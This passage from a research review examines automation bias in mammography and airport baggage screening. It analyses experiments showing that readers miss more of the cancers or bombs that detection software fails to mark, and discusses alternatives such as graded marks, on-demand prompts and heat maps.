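Across the four versions, people missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to detect. The difference was larger when every image carried a message, and larger when the message was "present" rather than "likely". People also missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message. The first version, which put a definite message on suspicious images and no message on the rest, led to the fewest misses overall. False alarms did not differ significantly among the four versions.

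Telling searchers explicitly that an image is clear may therefore do more harm than telling them nothing, even if the software's judgement is the same. In this experiment, the statement was weak evidence because the software missed a third of the cancers and correctly judged only two thirds of the healthy images clear. By Bayes' rule, a clear judgement should only have halved the odds of a cancer. About one in 19 of the images judged clear contained a cancer, compared with one in ten overall. But participants knew only that the software was sometimes wrong, and they got no feedback to help them learn how often.

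In the second version, participants missed more of the cancers with a "likely" message than of those without one, the opposite of what relying on the software should produce. The hesitant wording may have made them doubt the software, but this pattern did not appear in the fourth version, which used the same word. The researchers have no explanation for it.

These messages are close to what a rescuer would see if she looked at every drone photograph and software flagged some of them. The experiment shows that people responded to the absence of a flag. It had no unaided control, so it does not show that they found fewer of the cancers the software missed than they would have found by themselves.

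### Graded marks

Ordinary marks don't show the software's level of confidence. It may have rated one marked feature as almost certainly a target and another as only slightly likely to be one, and an unmarked feature may have scored just below the threshold for marking. In 2016, some of the researchers from the first letter experiments tested marks that showed these differences.

The task was simple and artificial. Each display had six patches of coloured dots, and a target patch tended to be slightly redder than the others. The simulated software had its own evidence about each patch, unrelated to the colours, so a person who combined both kinds of evidence could do better than with either alone. In the yes/no version, the software put a grey ring around suspicious patches, which included 90% of the targets and 10% of the other patches. In the graded version, every patch had a ring, and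 its colour showed how suspicious the patch was according to the software. Participants chose the most likely patch and rated their confidence that it was a target.

In the first experiment, which had 14 participants with usable data, people made better judgements with graded rings than with yes/no rings and were no slower. In a second experiment with 12 participants, the advantage was weaker, and it was similar whether targets appeared in 50% or 10% of displays. Graded rings were significantly better than yes/no rings that marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches, but not significantly better than stricter rings that marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches.

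A third experiment, with 15 participants, tested a compromise where the software marked only suspicious patches but graded those marks. This also worked better than yes/no marks and was not significantly worse than grading every patch, so part of the benefit seems to come from knowing which marks to take seriously. The compromise may suit real images better, since a mammogram or photograph is not divided into six patches.

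The study measured how well people separated targets from non-targets overall and did not count unmarked targets separately, so it can't show whether graded marks reduce the harm to detection of those targets. In principle, grading everything should help, because a target just below the software's usual cut-off would still get a moderately suspicious colour. But a target that the software rated as entirely harmless would still look harmless, perhaps more convincingly than if it had no colour. The compromise leaves all targets below the cut-off unmarked, as ordinary marks do.

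### What student observers and artificial targets can show

These experiments can collect far more misses than a clinic can. In the mammogram task with one familiar cancer, 24 people each saw 20 rare cancers on images with no box, giving 480 chances to miss one. Kunar and colleagues describe a study in which researchers added cancers to the normal work of a screening service and needed six months to collect 50 cases. A laboratory can also test poor arrangements of marks without putting patients at risk.

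Untrained people are reasonable subjects for questions about attention because they have the same eyes as radiologists and the same limits on how much they can examine at once. Like untrained searchers, radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare. A bright red box that draws a student's gaze probably draws a radiologist's too, at least at first. It is much less certain that the box keeps the radiologist from searching elsewhere, because she has practised a way of reading the whole image.

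The laboratory results apply less well to decisions about doubtful features. The planted cancers were clearly recognisable once a person looked at them, and participants saw the same few shapes repeatedly, so most misses were probably failures to look. Readers of real mammograms also see cancers and wrongly dismiss them. A missing mark could make this more common, and the laboratory tasks may have understated that effect.

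These experiments may have overstated how much hurried searching contributes to misses. Students judged hundreds or thousands of images for a small payment or course credit, often spending about a second on each, and a missed cancer harmed nobody. A screening reader has more time and much more reason to be careful. But she also sees cancers less often than most of these students did, which tends to increase misses.

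The simulated software is another reason not to apply the percentages outside the laboratory. In the Warwick experiments with boxes, it marked only 60% of cancers correctly, so participants often encountered its failures, although nobody pointed them out. People may rely more on software that seldom fails. The experiments also didn't imitate real software's tendency to leave the harder targets unmarked.

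The 2012 letter experiment remains the clearest laboratory evidence that marks can cause people to miss unmarked targets, because it compared aided and unaided observers on the same task and found a large loss. The 2019 study also had a proper control, but it showed the marks after a first search and found no significant loss. Either the timing of the marks or the targets might explain the different results, and none of these studies compared early marks, late marks and unaided search in one experiment. In a recent eye-tracking study of radiologists, reported in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), false AI suggestions changed how they searched an image, but correct ones did not.

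## Experiments with mammogram readers

Professional mammogram readers have more practice than students and more reason to be careful, but they may also trust good software more. Two experiments tested most directly how missing marks affect these readers, one with an early CAD tool and one with current AI. In both, readers recalled far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they could see its output. Both experiments may overstate this drop, for different reasons.

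### A radiologist who ignored the marks

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a research group in Pittsburgh. In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) had one radiologist read 120 mammograms containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. In one condition, the images had no marks. In four others, the marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

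One radiologist ignored every marked region and reported only areas elsewhere that looked suspicious. With no marks on the images, the radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities. With marks, the radiologist found between 43% and 60% of the abnormalities in unmarked areas, and a smaller share with 2 false marks per image than with 0.5.

The comparison is weak because it relies on one reader and uses different sets of abnormalities. The 76% covers all 95 abnormalities, while the lower figures cover only those without a mark, which would be about ten when the marks covered 90%. It is unclear whether the unmarked abnormalities were as easy to see as the rest. If they were harder to see, part of the drop would have occurred even without any marks.

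The marks also made abnormalities rarer in the areas left to search, and that rarity alone could have led the radiologist to miss more of them. An unmarked image set had 95 abnormalities in 120 images, but when 90% of them were marked, the unmarked areas held only about one abnormality per dozen images.

Neither problem explains the effect of the extra false marks as easily, because adding false marks doesn't make the remaining abnormalities rarer and, provided the same ones stayed unmarked, shouldn't make them fainter. The most likely explanation is that marks draw the eye even when the reader has decided to ignore them. Poller and colleagues warned that with a poor tool, the losses in unmarked areas might cancel the gains in marked ones.

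The Pittsburgh group also varied the accuracy of the marks in a 2001 study and in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004). Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues wrote in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) that the 2001 results strongly suggest that incorrect marks biased the radiologists.

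### Cancers that an early tool missed

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong when the software misses a cancer. Their data from a British trial of CAD included only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, including 20 chosen because the software had missed them.

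Twenty readers from the trial went through the new set with CAD, looking at the films before the marks. On average they recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers used CAD in the trial. The researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same 60 cases without CAD to find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, which means recalling a woman with cancer or not recalling a healthy one.

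| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that CAD marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks on the images | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The differences for both kinds of missed cancer were statistically significant. For seven of the cancers with no marks, at most two of the 20 readers with CAD recalled the woman, and for two of those seven, none did. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six recalled one of those two women and four recalled the other.

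In the top row, readers with CAD did slightly worse even on the cancers it had marked correctly. The difference was not statistically significant, but correct marks ought to help, so the result is a reason for caution about the comparison. The readers with CAD may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would also explain why they did better on the healthy cases.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this reluctance matters. On images with no marks, readers with CAD wrongly recalled 6% of the healthy women, and readers without it recalled 12%. If the unaided readers had raised their threshold for recall enough to match the 6%, they would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers instead of 46%. The readers with CAD recalled 21%. A higher threshold could therefore account for a little over half of the gap, and the rest seems to be because readers with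 CAD were less able to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

By the same calculation, stricter unaided readers would have recalled 55% of the cancers for which CAD marked only other places. The readers with CAD recalled 53%, so the misplaced marks seem to have done little harm beyond that of the extra strictness, unless recalls that were correct by chance hid some of the harm.

It is unclear why the readers with CAD were stricter. Reliance on the software should make people stricter about unmarked cases and more lenient about marked ones, but these readers seem to have been stricter about both. The two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers added the second group only after seeing the surprising results from the first, so they couldn't assign readers at random. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists,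 compared with six of the 19 without it. Most of the others were radiographers or breast clinicians.

Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to find. Six of the most experienced readers from the second group looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. They judged difficulty well, since their guesses about how many colleagues would recall each case correlated closely with the actual numbers (0.84). From their comments, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Four of these cases had no computer marks, and two had marks away from the cancer.

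With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. For cancers with marks elsewhere, they recalled 55% with CAD and 67% without it. Both differences were still significant, so invisible cancers don't explain the result. With 39 readers, the gap is unlikely to be due to which readers took part. But only five unmarked cancers remained, and the gap might have been much larger or smaller with five different ones.

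The software was also far less reliable than the readers had reason to expect. It missed two thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about 30% in the trial. Each set of 60 cases in the trial had one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases was a cancer, compared with one in three in the new set.

The researchers had tried to disguise this change, for example by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to what the readers had seen before. They seem to have succeeded. Ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found the marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

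If these readers had learned in the trial that unmarked cases were usually healthy, it was reasonable for them to expect the same in the test, although it was no longer true there. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when software gets worse and nobody notices, but it probably overstates the harm from software that performs as its users expect.

The original trial provides a hint that readers were reassured when CAD marked nothing. Each reader judged every case both with and without CAD, and about 28% of the decisions differed between the two readings. When readers were unsure about a healthy woman in the reading without CAD, their decisions with CAD tended to shift towards not recalling her. Decisions about women with cancer showed no such systematic shift. Some of the changes were surely random, because experts often disagree with themselves, but chance alone would not be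 expected to shift decisions in one direction for healthy women only.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers using CAD assessed mammograms from 315 women with cancer and 861 healthy women. They were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had marks, and for masses, recalls were more common when the marks were larger. But a feature that gets a large mark probably also looks suspicious to a person, so the marks may not have caused the recalls. A larger sample would not settle this without unaided readings for comparison.

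### Whether better readers lose more

The original British trial found no significant average effect of CAD on sensitivity or false alarms. Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that benefits and harms were cancelling out, so they reanalysed the trial's data. The trial was better designed for this than the 2004 experiments because all 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without CAD, in random order and at least a week apart.

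The researchers defined each of the 60 cancers' difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They defined each reader's ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted two statistical models that predicted the chance of a recall from difficulty and ability, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it, and subtracted one model's predictions from the other's.

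The pattern in the models led them to split the readers and the cancers into groups:

- The 44 readers with lower scores recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
- The six readers with the highest scores recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

CAD had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones. The best readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers without CAD and about 26% with it. The other readers recalled 29% without CAD. This resembles the spell-checking experiment described earlier, in which the software's misses most affected people with strong verbal skills.

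CAD may help weak readers, but the evidence that it hinders strong ones is thin. Six readers and 15 cancers give 90 decisions, and the 14.5-point difference is about 13 of them. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and they call the analysis exploratory.

Another difficulty is regression to the mean. The six best readers were ranked as the best partly on their unaided readings, which also served as the baseline. Readers picked for unusually good performance will tend to do a little worse next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence because ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08).

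The reanalysis also doesn't show that missing marks caused the loss. The researchers found no significant effect on the best readers, either for cancers CAD had marked correctly or for those it had not. In the fitted models, the largest estimated loss for a strong reader was on correctly marked cancers of medium difficulty. Good readers may have learned to distrust a tool that produces so many false marks, and so dismissed some correct ones.

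Other experiments have not shown that CAD makes experts perform worse. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 20 readers judged 100 cases. With CAD, average sensitivity rose from 81% to 84% among the seven breast radiologists and from 75% to 78% among the 13 less specialised readers. Neither change was significant. Sensitivity rose from 83% to 87% among the three radiologists with at least ten years' experience, but three people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

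CAD can raise radiologists' sensitivity even when it misses about half of the cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 older mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening result. The software marked 16 of these cancers. The radiologists identified 32% of all 31 cancers without CAD and 42% with it. This seems to be the opposite of what Alberdi and colleagues found.

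But all 19 radiologists also recalled more women with CAD, and recalls of women without cancer rose from 17% to 24%. In signal detection terms, the gap between the curves for healthy and cancerous cases barely changed, from 0.50 standard deviations without CAD to 0.51 with it. The radiologists became more willing to recall women but no better at telling healthy cases from cancerous ones. CAD marked 82% of the negative cases, so readers had many marks to worry about and few unmarked images to reassure them. CAD's effect on sensitivity may depend as much on how it shifts readers' threshold for recall as on what it helps them see.

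### The same comparison with current AI

Software has improved a great deal since these experiments, so readers now have better reasons to trust it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. In this eye-tracking study, only false suggestions changed how radiologists searched. The readers judged 60 cases without help, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system from Lunit. The software scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

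The researchers chose cases that included many AI errors. The AI had correctly marked the cancer in 26 of the 40 women who had it and missed it in the other 14. It had also put marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established who had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten women recalled) to 39% with it (five or six). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this difference in the version of the study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. The study's authors call it a pilot study.

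This is stronger evidence than the 2004 experiments for two reasons. The same people read the same cases with and without computer-aided detection, so a difference between two groups of readers can't explain the loss. The readers also found 71% of these cancers unaided, so most of the cancers were clearly visible.

The study's weak point is that everyone read without AI first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the results. If readers remembered some of the cases, this might have helped them in the second round and hidden part of the harm. But they may also have become less willing in general to recall women for further tests by then.

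Readers also recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women whose images the AI had falsely marked. They wrongly recalled 79% of these women without AI and 61% with it, so specificity (the share correctly not recalled) rose from 21% to 39%. If readers had only raised their threshold for recall enough to produce that change, recalls of the cancers the AI missed would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. This is a crude calculation from medians, but it suggests that the missing marks may not explain the whole 32-point fall.

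The software's scores are another possible explanation for the results on the healthy cases. One healthy woman's mammogram had three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported something suspicious there without AI, and two did so with it. Readers may have taken the low scores to mean that the AI had assessed the feature and rated it probably harmless. If so, marks with low scores reassured them, much as missing marks might have done for the cancers. If recalls held steady or rose for the 26 correctly marked cancers, a general reluctance to recall would be an unlikely explanation.

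Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often when they used AI to read mammograms with cancers the AI had not marked, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. That seems too strong, because the difference is about one fixation in a 30-second reading, while recalls fell by almost half. Readers may more often have looked at the cancer and then decided against a recall, with no mark to support one.

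Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers' abstract reports this for the healthy cases with false marks, while AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. But marks slowed reading, from a median of 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

Hall lists limits that the researchers acknowledge, including the small number of healthy cases without marks, the use of one company's software, and the readers' limited experience with AI. People who use AI every day might learn which cancers it tends to miss, but they might also come to trust it more. In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who are used to good software could overlook a drop in its performance after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. The readers in the 2004 experiments seem to have overlooked a similar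 drop in performance.

### How AI can raise accuracy and still cause misses

The eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, in which AI support improved detection, seems at first to contradict these results. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published it in *Radiology* in 2025 as *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve radiologists judged mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system called Transpara.

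Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that the radiologists' AUC was 4% higher with AI. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman. Hall found no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. So the radiologists ranked the cases better with AI, but the study does not establish that they recalled more of the women with cancer.

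With AI, radiologists also spent longer looking at the areas that contained lesions (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and fixated on less of the breast (9.5%, down from 11.1%), according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while a high score prompted a more careful look.

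Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cancers in their set, whereas Taib and colleagues picked out the ones that the AI had missed. The earlier break-even calculation shows how both results can be true.

Suppose AI support lowers recalls by 32 points for the cancers the software misses, as in the British study. If the software misses 10% of cancers, recalls of the other 90% have to rise by only 3.6 points to break even. If it misses 35%, as in the test set that Taib and colleagues built, they have to rise by about 17 points. The 32-point loss is therefore not the pooled change in readers' performance with AI, and readers whose average accuracy improves with AI may still recall fewer of the cancers the software misses.

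*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists using AI detected cancers at a rate close to that of breast specialists. Such success in ordinary use is not evidence against the effect, because the radiologists could still have missed more of the cancers that the AI did not mark.

AI does not always narrow the search. Matsumoto and colleagues tracked the eyes of radiologists reading chest X-rays. With the AI's boxes, the radiologists looked at the nodule or mass sooner and for longer, but they also took longer over each X-ray and covered more of the lungs. The study had only three readers, so this may not be typical, but it suggests that a mark need not draw attention away from the rest of the image if the reader has time to spare.

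None of these studies can show how often the software's misses cause a missed cancer in a real clinic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cautions that a test set full of cancers may make readers more vigilant than they would be at work. That vigilance might lead them to examine unmarked images more carefully. If so, the experiments could understate the proportion of unmarked cancers that readers miss, even though unmarked cancers are far more common in the experiments than in clinics.

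### Ratings that turn out to be wrong

Software can also assess the whole mammogram. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how far radiologists follow such an assessment when it is wrong. RSNA (2023) announced the results, warning that incorrect AI advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram was a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

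| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they compare ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones. Unlike the other experiments' results, they therefore include any help that radiologists got from the right suggestions. The comparison lacks ratings of the same mammograms with no suggestion. A wrong rating also influences the reader more directly than a missing mark does, because it supplies a conclusion. It is closer to the "Cancer Absent" message in the Warwick experiments than to an image with no box.

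Experience protected these radiologists somewhat, whereas the reanalysis of the British trial suggested the opposite. The two results may reflect different effects of experience. An experienced reader is better at recognizing that an explicit rating is wrong, but she also finds more of the difficult cancers unaided, so she has more correct findings that a missing mark could lead her to dismiss.

In an experiment published in *European Radiology* in 2026, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues took genuine AI ratings and altered 30% of them by one category. Six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they followed the altered rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before judging the case themselves. When they saw it only after a first reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 34% of cases.

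Making radiologists commit to an answer first gave them almost no protection. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since a reader who sees the rating first might have given the same wrong answer unaided. The second is more troubling, because in those cases the radiologist had already got the answer right. Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless recommend an unaided first reading with a written record, which would at least let a clinic find out how often the software leads its readers to abandon a correct decision.

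### Changing what the software shows

If readers see unmarked cancers and dismiss them, it may help to change what the software shows, for example by hiding its marks until the reader asks about a particular spot. In 2012, Dutch researchers compared this arrangement with ordinary marks for malignant masses. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that radiologists were more accurate when they had to query a location to see its mark and score.

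This system can only help a reader judge what she has already noticed, so it can't point out a cancer she has overlooked. It beat ordinary marks, which suggests that many errors with masses are errors of judgement, or that unwanted marks do a good deal of harm. The system also avoids showing her an unmarked image that the software appears to have cleared. But if she queries a faint cancer and the software shows nothing there, she may be even more reassured than by an unmarked image, because she seems to have got an answer to a specific question.

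The Warwick students did worse when marks were available on request, but they had to request the output for a whole image. A radiologist who can click on a doubtful spot has a more specific reason to ask and more interest in the answer.

Pesapane and colleagues repeated their test with heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the AI's rating. Radiologists then followed the altered ratings about half as often, in 18% of cases when the rating came first and 17% when it came second. However, each radiologist had already read the same examinations twice by then, at intervals of at least a month, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Heat maps are probably more useful against false alarms than against misses, because a reader can recognize the AI's mistake when the map highlights a harmless fold of tissue but has nothing to check when the map highlights nothing.

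Another proposal is to warn readers when the AI's confidence is low. Hall reported on a system that does this in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (December 2026). It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. That predictive value means that about one in 19 of the mammograms judged clear came from a woman with cancer, so the test cases must have included far more cancer than ordinary screening does. A warning could stop a reader from relying too much on the absence of a mark, provided that the AI has low confidence about the cancers it misses. If it classifies a cancer as healthy tissue with high confidence, the reader will see neither a mark nor a warning.

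## Experiments with baggage X-ray images

Baggage screeners have to look for guns, knives, bombs and other forbidden items among whatever passengers packed, while mammogram readers look for one disease in an organ they know well. Bag contents are so unpredictable that screeners have few expectations about where in the image an item will be (*Using eye movements to understand how security screeners*, 2019). Screeners also have only seconds per bag, and the software often marks only explosives.

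A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires, and trained screeners recognise these parts well. A bare explosive is much harder to spot because it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Real bombs are extremely rare, but airports insert stored images of threats into the X-rays of real bags and send testers through with simulated threats. As a result, about 1–2% of the images a screener sees contain a simulated explosive, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security.

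### Marks on an item and alarms for the whole bag

Much of the research used students, who can recognise a gun or a knife without special training. In 2005 Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students search greyscale X-rays of bags for knives using simulated detection software. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that marking a location helped these students, especially when the software was reliable, but that they missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. The effect of a misplaced mark is the difference between this miss rate and the rate for the same knives without the software.

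Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared two software alerts, a green circle around a suspicious item and a green border around the whole image, which did not show where the item was. A control group searched without either. Making the software more reliable helped people who saw the circle, but made little difference to those who saw the border. When Goh removed the software for a second session, people who had used it did better than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable circle did best. People with the circle had spent longer looking at the targets than people with the border, which may have taught them what to look for.

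Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, later tested 140 people, 20 of them without software. Here too, marks on a location led to better detection and faster answers than whole-bag alarms did. Letting people choose between the two, or turn both off, brought no benefit.

*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) compared location marks with advice to "stop" or "pass" the bag. Participants saw each bag for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. When the software was right 90% of the time, both kinds of help improved detection, and location marks improved it more. When it was right 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance, the benefit disappeared.

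Liechty also fitted curves to show how accuracy rose with viewing time and then levelled off. Reliable location marks raised the level at which accuracy settled but did not detectably change how quickly it reached that level, so the marks seem to have done more than save time.

As in the mammogram experiments, these averages can rise even when people find fewer of the unmarked targets. A whole-bag alarm can't draw attention to the wrong part of the bag, so it might do less harm than a location mark when the software is wrong, even though it helps less on average.

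False marks can also lower performance without causing more misses. In 2020, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, gave 120 students software whose false marks fell either on objects that resembled a weapon or on objects that did not. Students were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones when the falsely marked objects looked like weapons. The distance between the signal detection curves for dangerous and harmless bags was 2.1 standard deviations instead of 2.6. The group averages imply that these students called about 20% of harmless bags dangerous, instead of about 7%, while finding at least as many of the targets.

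Half the students had also read an explanation of why the software makes mistakes. It did not improve their detection, and it slowed their answers from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds on bags that contained a target. The explanation was brief and gave no examples, so practice with the software's mistakes might work better.

### Searching against the clock

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested 45 novices, who had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person examined. For half the experiment, software labelled each bag "threat item" or "no threat" without marking a location.

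The software slightly reduced people's accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3% of answers correct. The whole loss came from false alarms, which rose from about 13% to 17% of the harmless bags. People found about 90% of the guns and knives with or without the software, although the software correctly flagged 29 out of every 30. So they must have missed some targets that it had flagged.

With the software, people also stopped searching harmless bags sooner and uncovered less of them. Most of these bags carried a "no threat" message, so people seem to have relied on the software. It is unclear whether the shorter searches led to missed targets, because the software missed only one target in each block of 60 bags. The 45 participants therefore had a total of 90 chances to miss a target with a "no threat" message.

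Time pressure reduced accuracy much more than the software did. People with 5 seconds got 83.7% of answers right, compared with 90.4% for those with 10 seconds, but they did not depend more on the software. Some earlier studies found that extreme time pressure increased dependence, and 5 seconds may have been too long to have that effect.

The researchers also put 70% of the targets in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds to search, people found targets equally often wherever they were. With 5 seconds, their detection rate was about 5 percentage points lower in the other three quarters. Searching the likely places first therefore did not make people miss more targets when they had time to finish. Marks that draw the eye might likewise do more harm when time is short, though this experiment did not include such marks.

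### Alarms that screeners ignore

A correct alarm can also fail to help, because people who have seen many false alarms may ignore it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. CASRA describes a 2020 experiment in which professional screeners each used one of three simulated systems that drew frames around possible explosives.

| Simulated software | Explosives framed | False alarms on other bags | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
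|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on about as many alarms as there were correct alarms. They acted on correct alarms more often than on false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But with the first system, they ignored about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives. A 30% chance of explosives is ample reason to open a bag, because a hand search does so little harm compared with a bomb on a plane.

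At a real checkpoint, an even smaller share of alarms would be correct. If 1–2% of images contain a simulated explosive, about 4–8% of the first system's alarms would be correct, and about 11–20% of the second's. Screeners might then ignore alarms more often than they did in the experiment.

By contrast, screeners found 79–88% of complete bombs, even with the system that framed only 21% of them. If they found every framed bomb, they must also have found at least 73% of the unframed ones. People don't need software to point out a target they can easily recognise. Screeners also had little reason to rely on a system that was inactive for most bags.

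### Bombs without a frame

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues made bombs much harder to recognise. Every bomb, gun and knife was inside an electronic device, such as a notebook computer or a kettle, which concealed the telltale parts. The analysis covered 98 professional screeners from one airport, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group saw the devices in separate trays and had no software. The second also saw them in separate trays, but software marked 12 of the 16 bombs with red frames. The third also had 12 bombs marked, but the devices were inside packed bags.

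Screeners using the software missed 60% of the bombs it did not frame in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied too much on the software. The miss rates alone are not enough to show this, because these bombs were also hard to find without the software.

Screeners who saw trays with frames found a little over half of all the bombs. The unaided group found significantly fewer, so it must have missed about half or more. With groups of this size, a difference much smaller than eight percentage points would probably not have been significant, which suggests that unaided screeners missed at least 54%. The 60% miss rate for unframed bombs may therefore be little or no higher than the unaided rate.

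Even this comparison is imperfect, because the unaided rate covers all 16 bombs and the 60% covers only four. Two of the unframed bombs were in notebooks and two in other devices. Screeners with the software missed 83% of the unframed bombs in notebooks and 60% of the others, although the type of device did not significantly affect bomb detection overall. Perhaps the two unframed notebook bombs were very hard to see. The unaided group saw the same bombs in the same trays, so the researchers could check this by comparing the two groups on those four images.

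Several other results count against the idea that a missing frame made screeners careless. The software never marked guns or knives, so most images of these weapons had no frame, and screeners who hurried through such images would have missed more weapons. But the software had no effect on how many guns and knives they found, and it didn't speed up their answers. When devices were in trays, false alarms rose with the software from about 5% to 9%, and the rate was also 9% on images without a frame. Screeners who were reassured by a missing frame should have raised fewer false alarms on those images.

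The extra false alarms could also mean that the software made screeners somewhat worse at telling unframed bombs from harmless objects. People who report bombs more readily should find more of them, but these screeners may not have found more of the unframed ones. This explanation assumes that the four unframed bombs were no harder to detect than the rest, and four bombs are too few to settle the question.

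The 82% miss rate is harder to interpret because no unaided group searched devices inside bags. Screeners who saw devices in bags gave false alarms on 3% of the harmless images without frames, compared with 9% for those who saw devices in trays. Both groups distinguished unframed bombs from harmless images about equally well, with a separation (d′) of about 1.0 standard deviations for bags and 1.1 for trays. If the screeners who saw trays had been as reluctant to report a bomb, they would have missed about 79% of the unframed bombs. A stricter threshold can therefore account for nearly all of the increase from 60% to 82%.

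Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners rely more on software when the task is too difficult for them to judge whether the software is right. This could explain the stricter threshold, but so could a reluctance to call anything in a cluttered bag a bomb. Screeners found slightly more knives in bags despite the clutter, so any reluctance seems to have been specific to bombs. Having another group search the packed bags without the software would have helped to separate these explanations.

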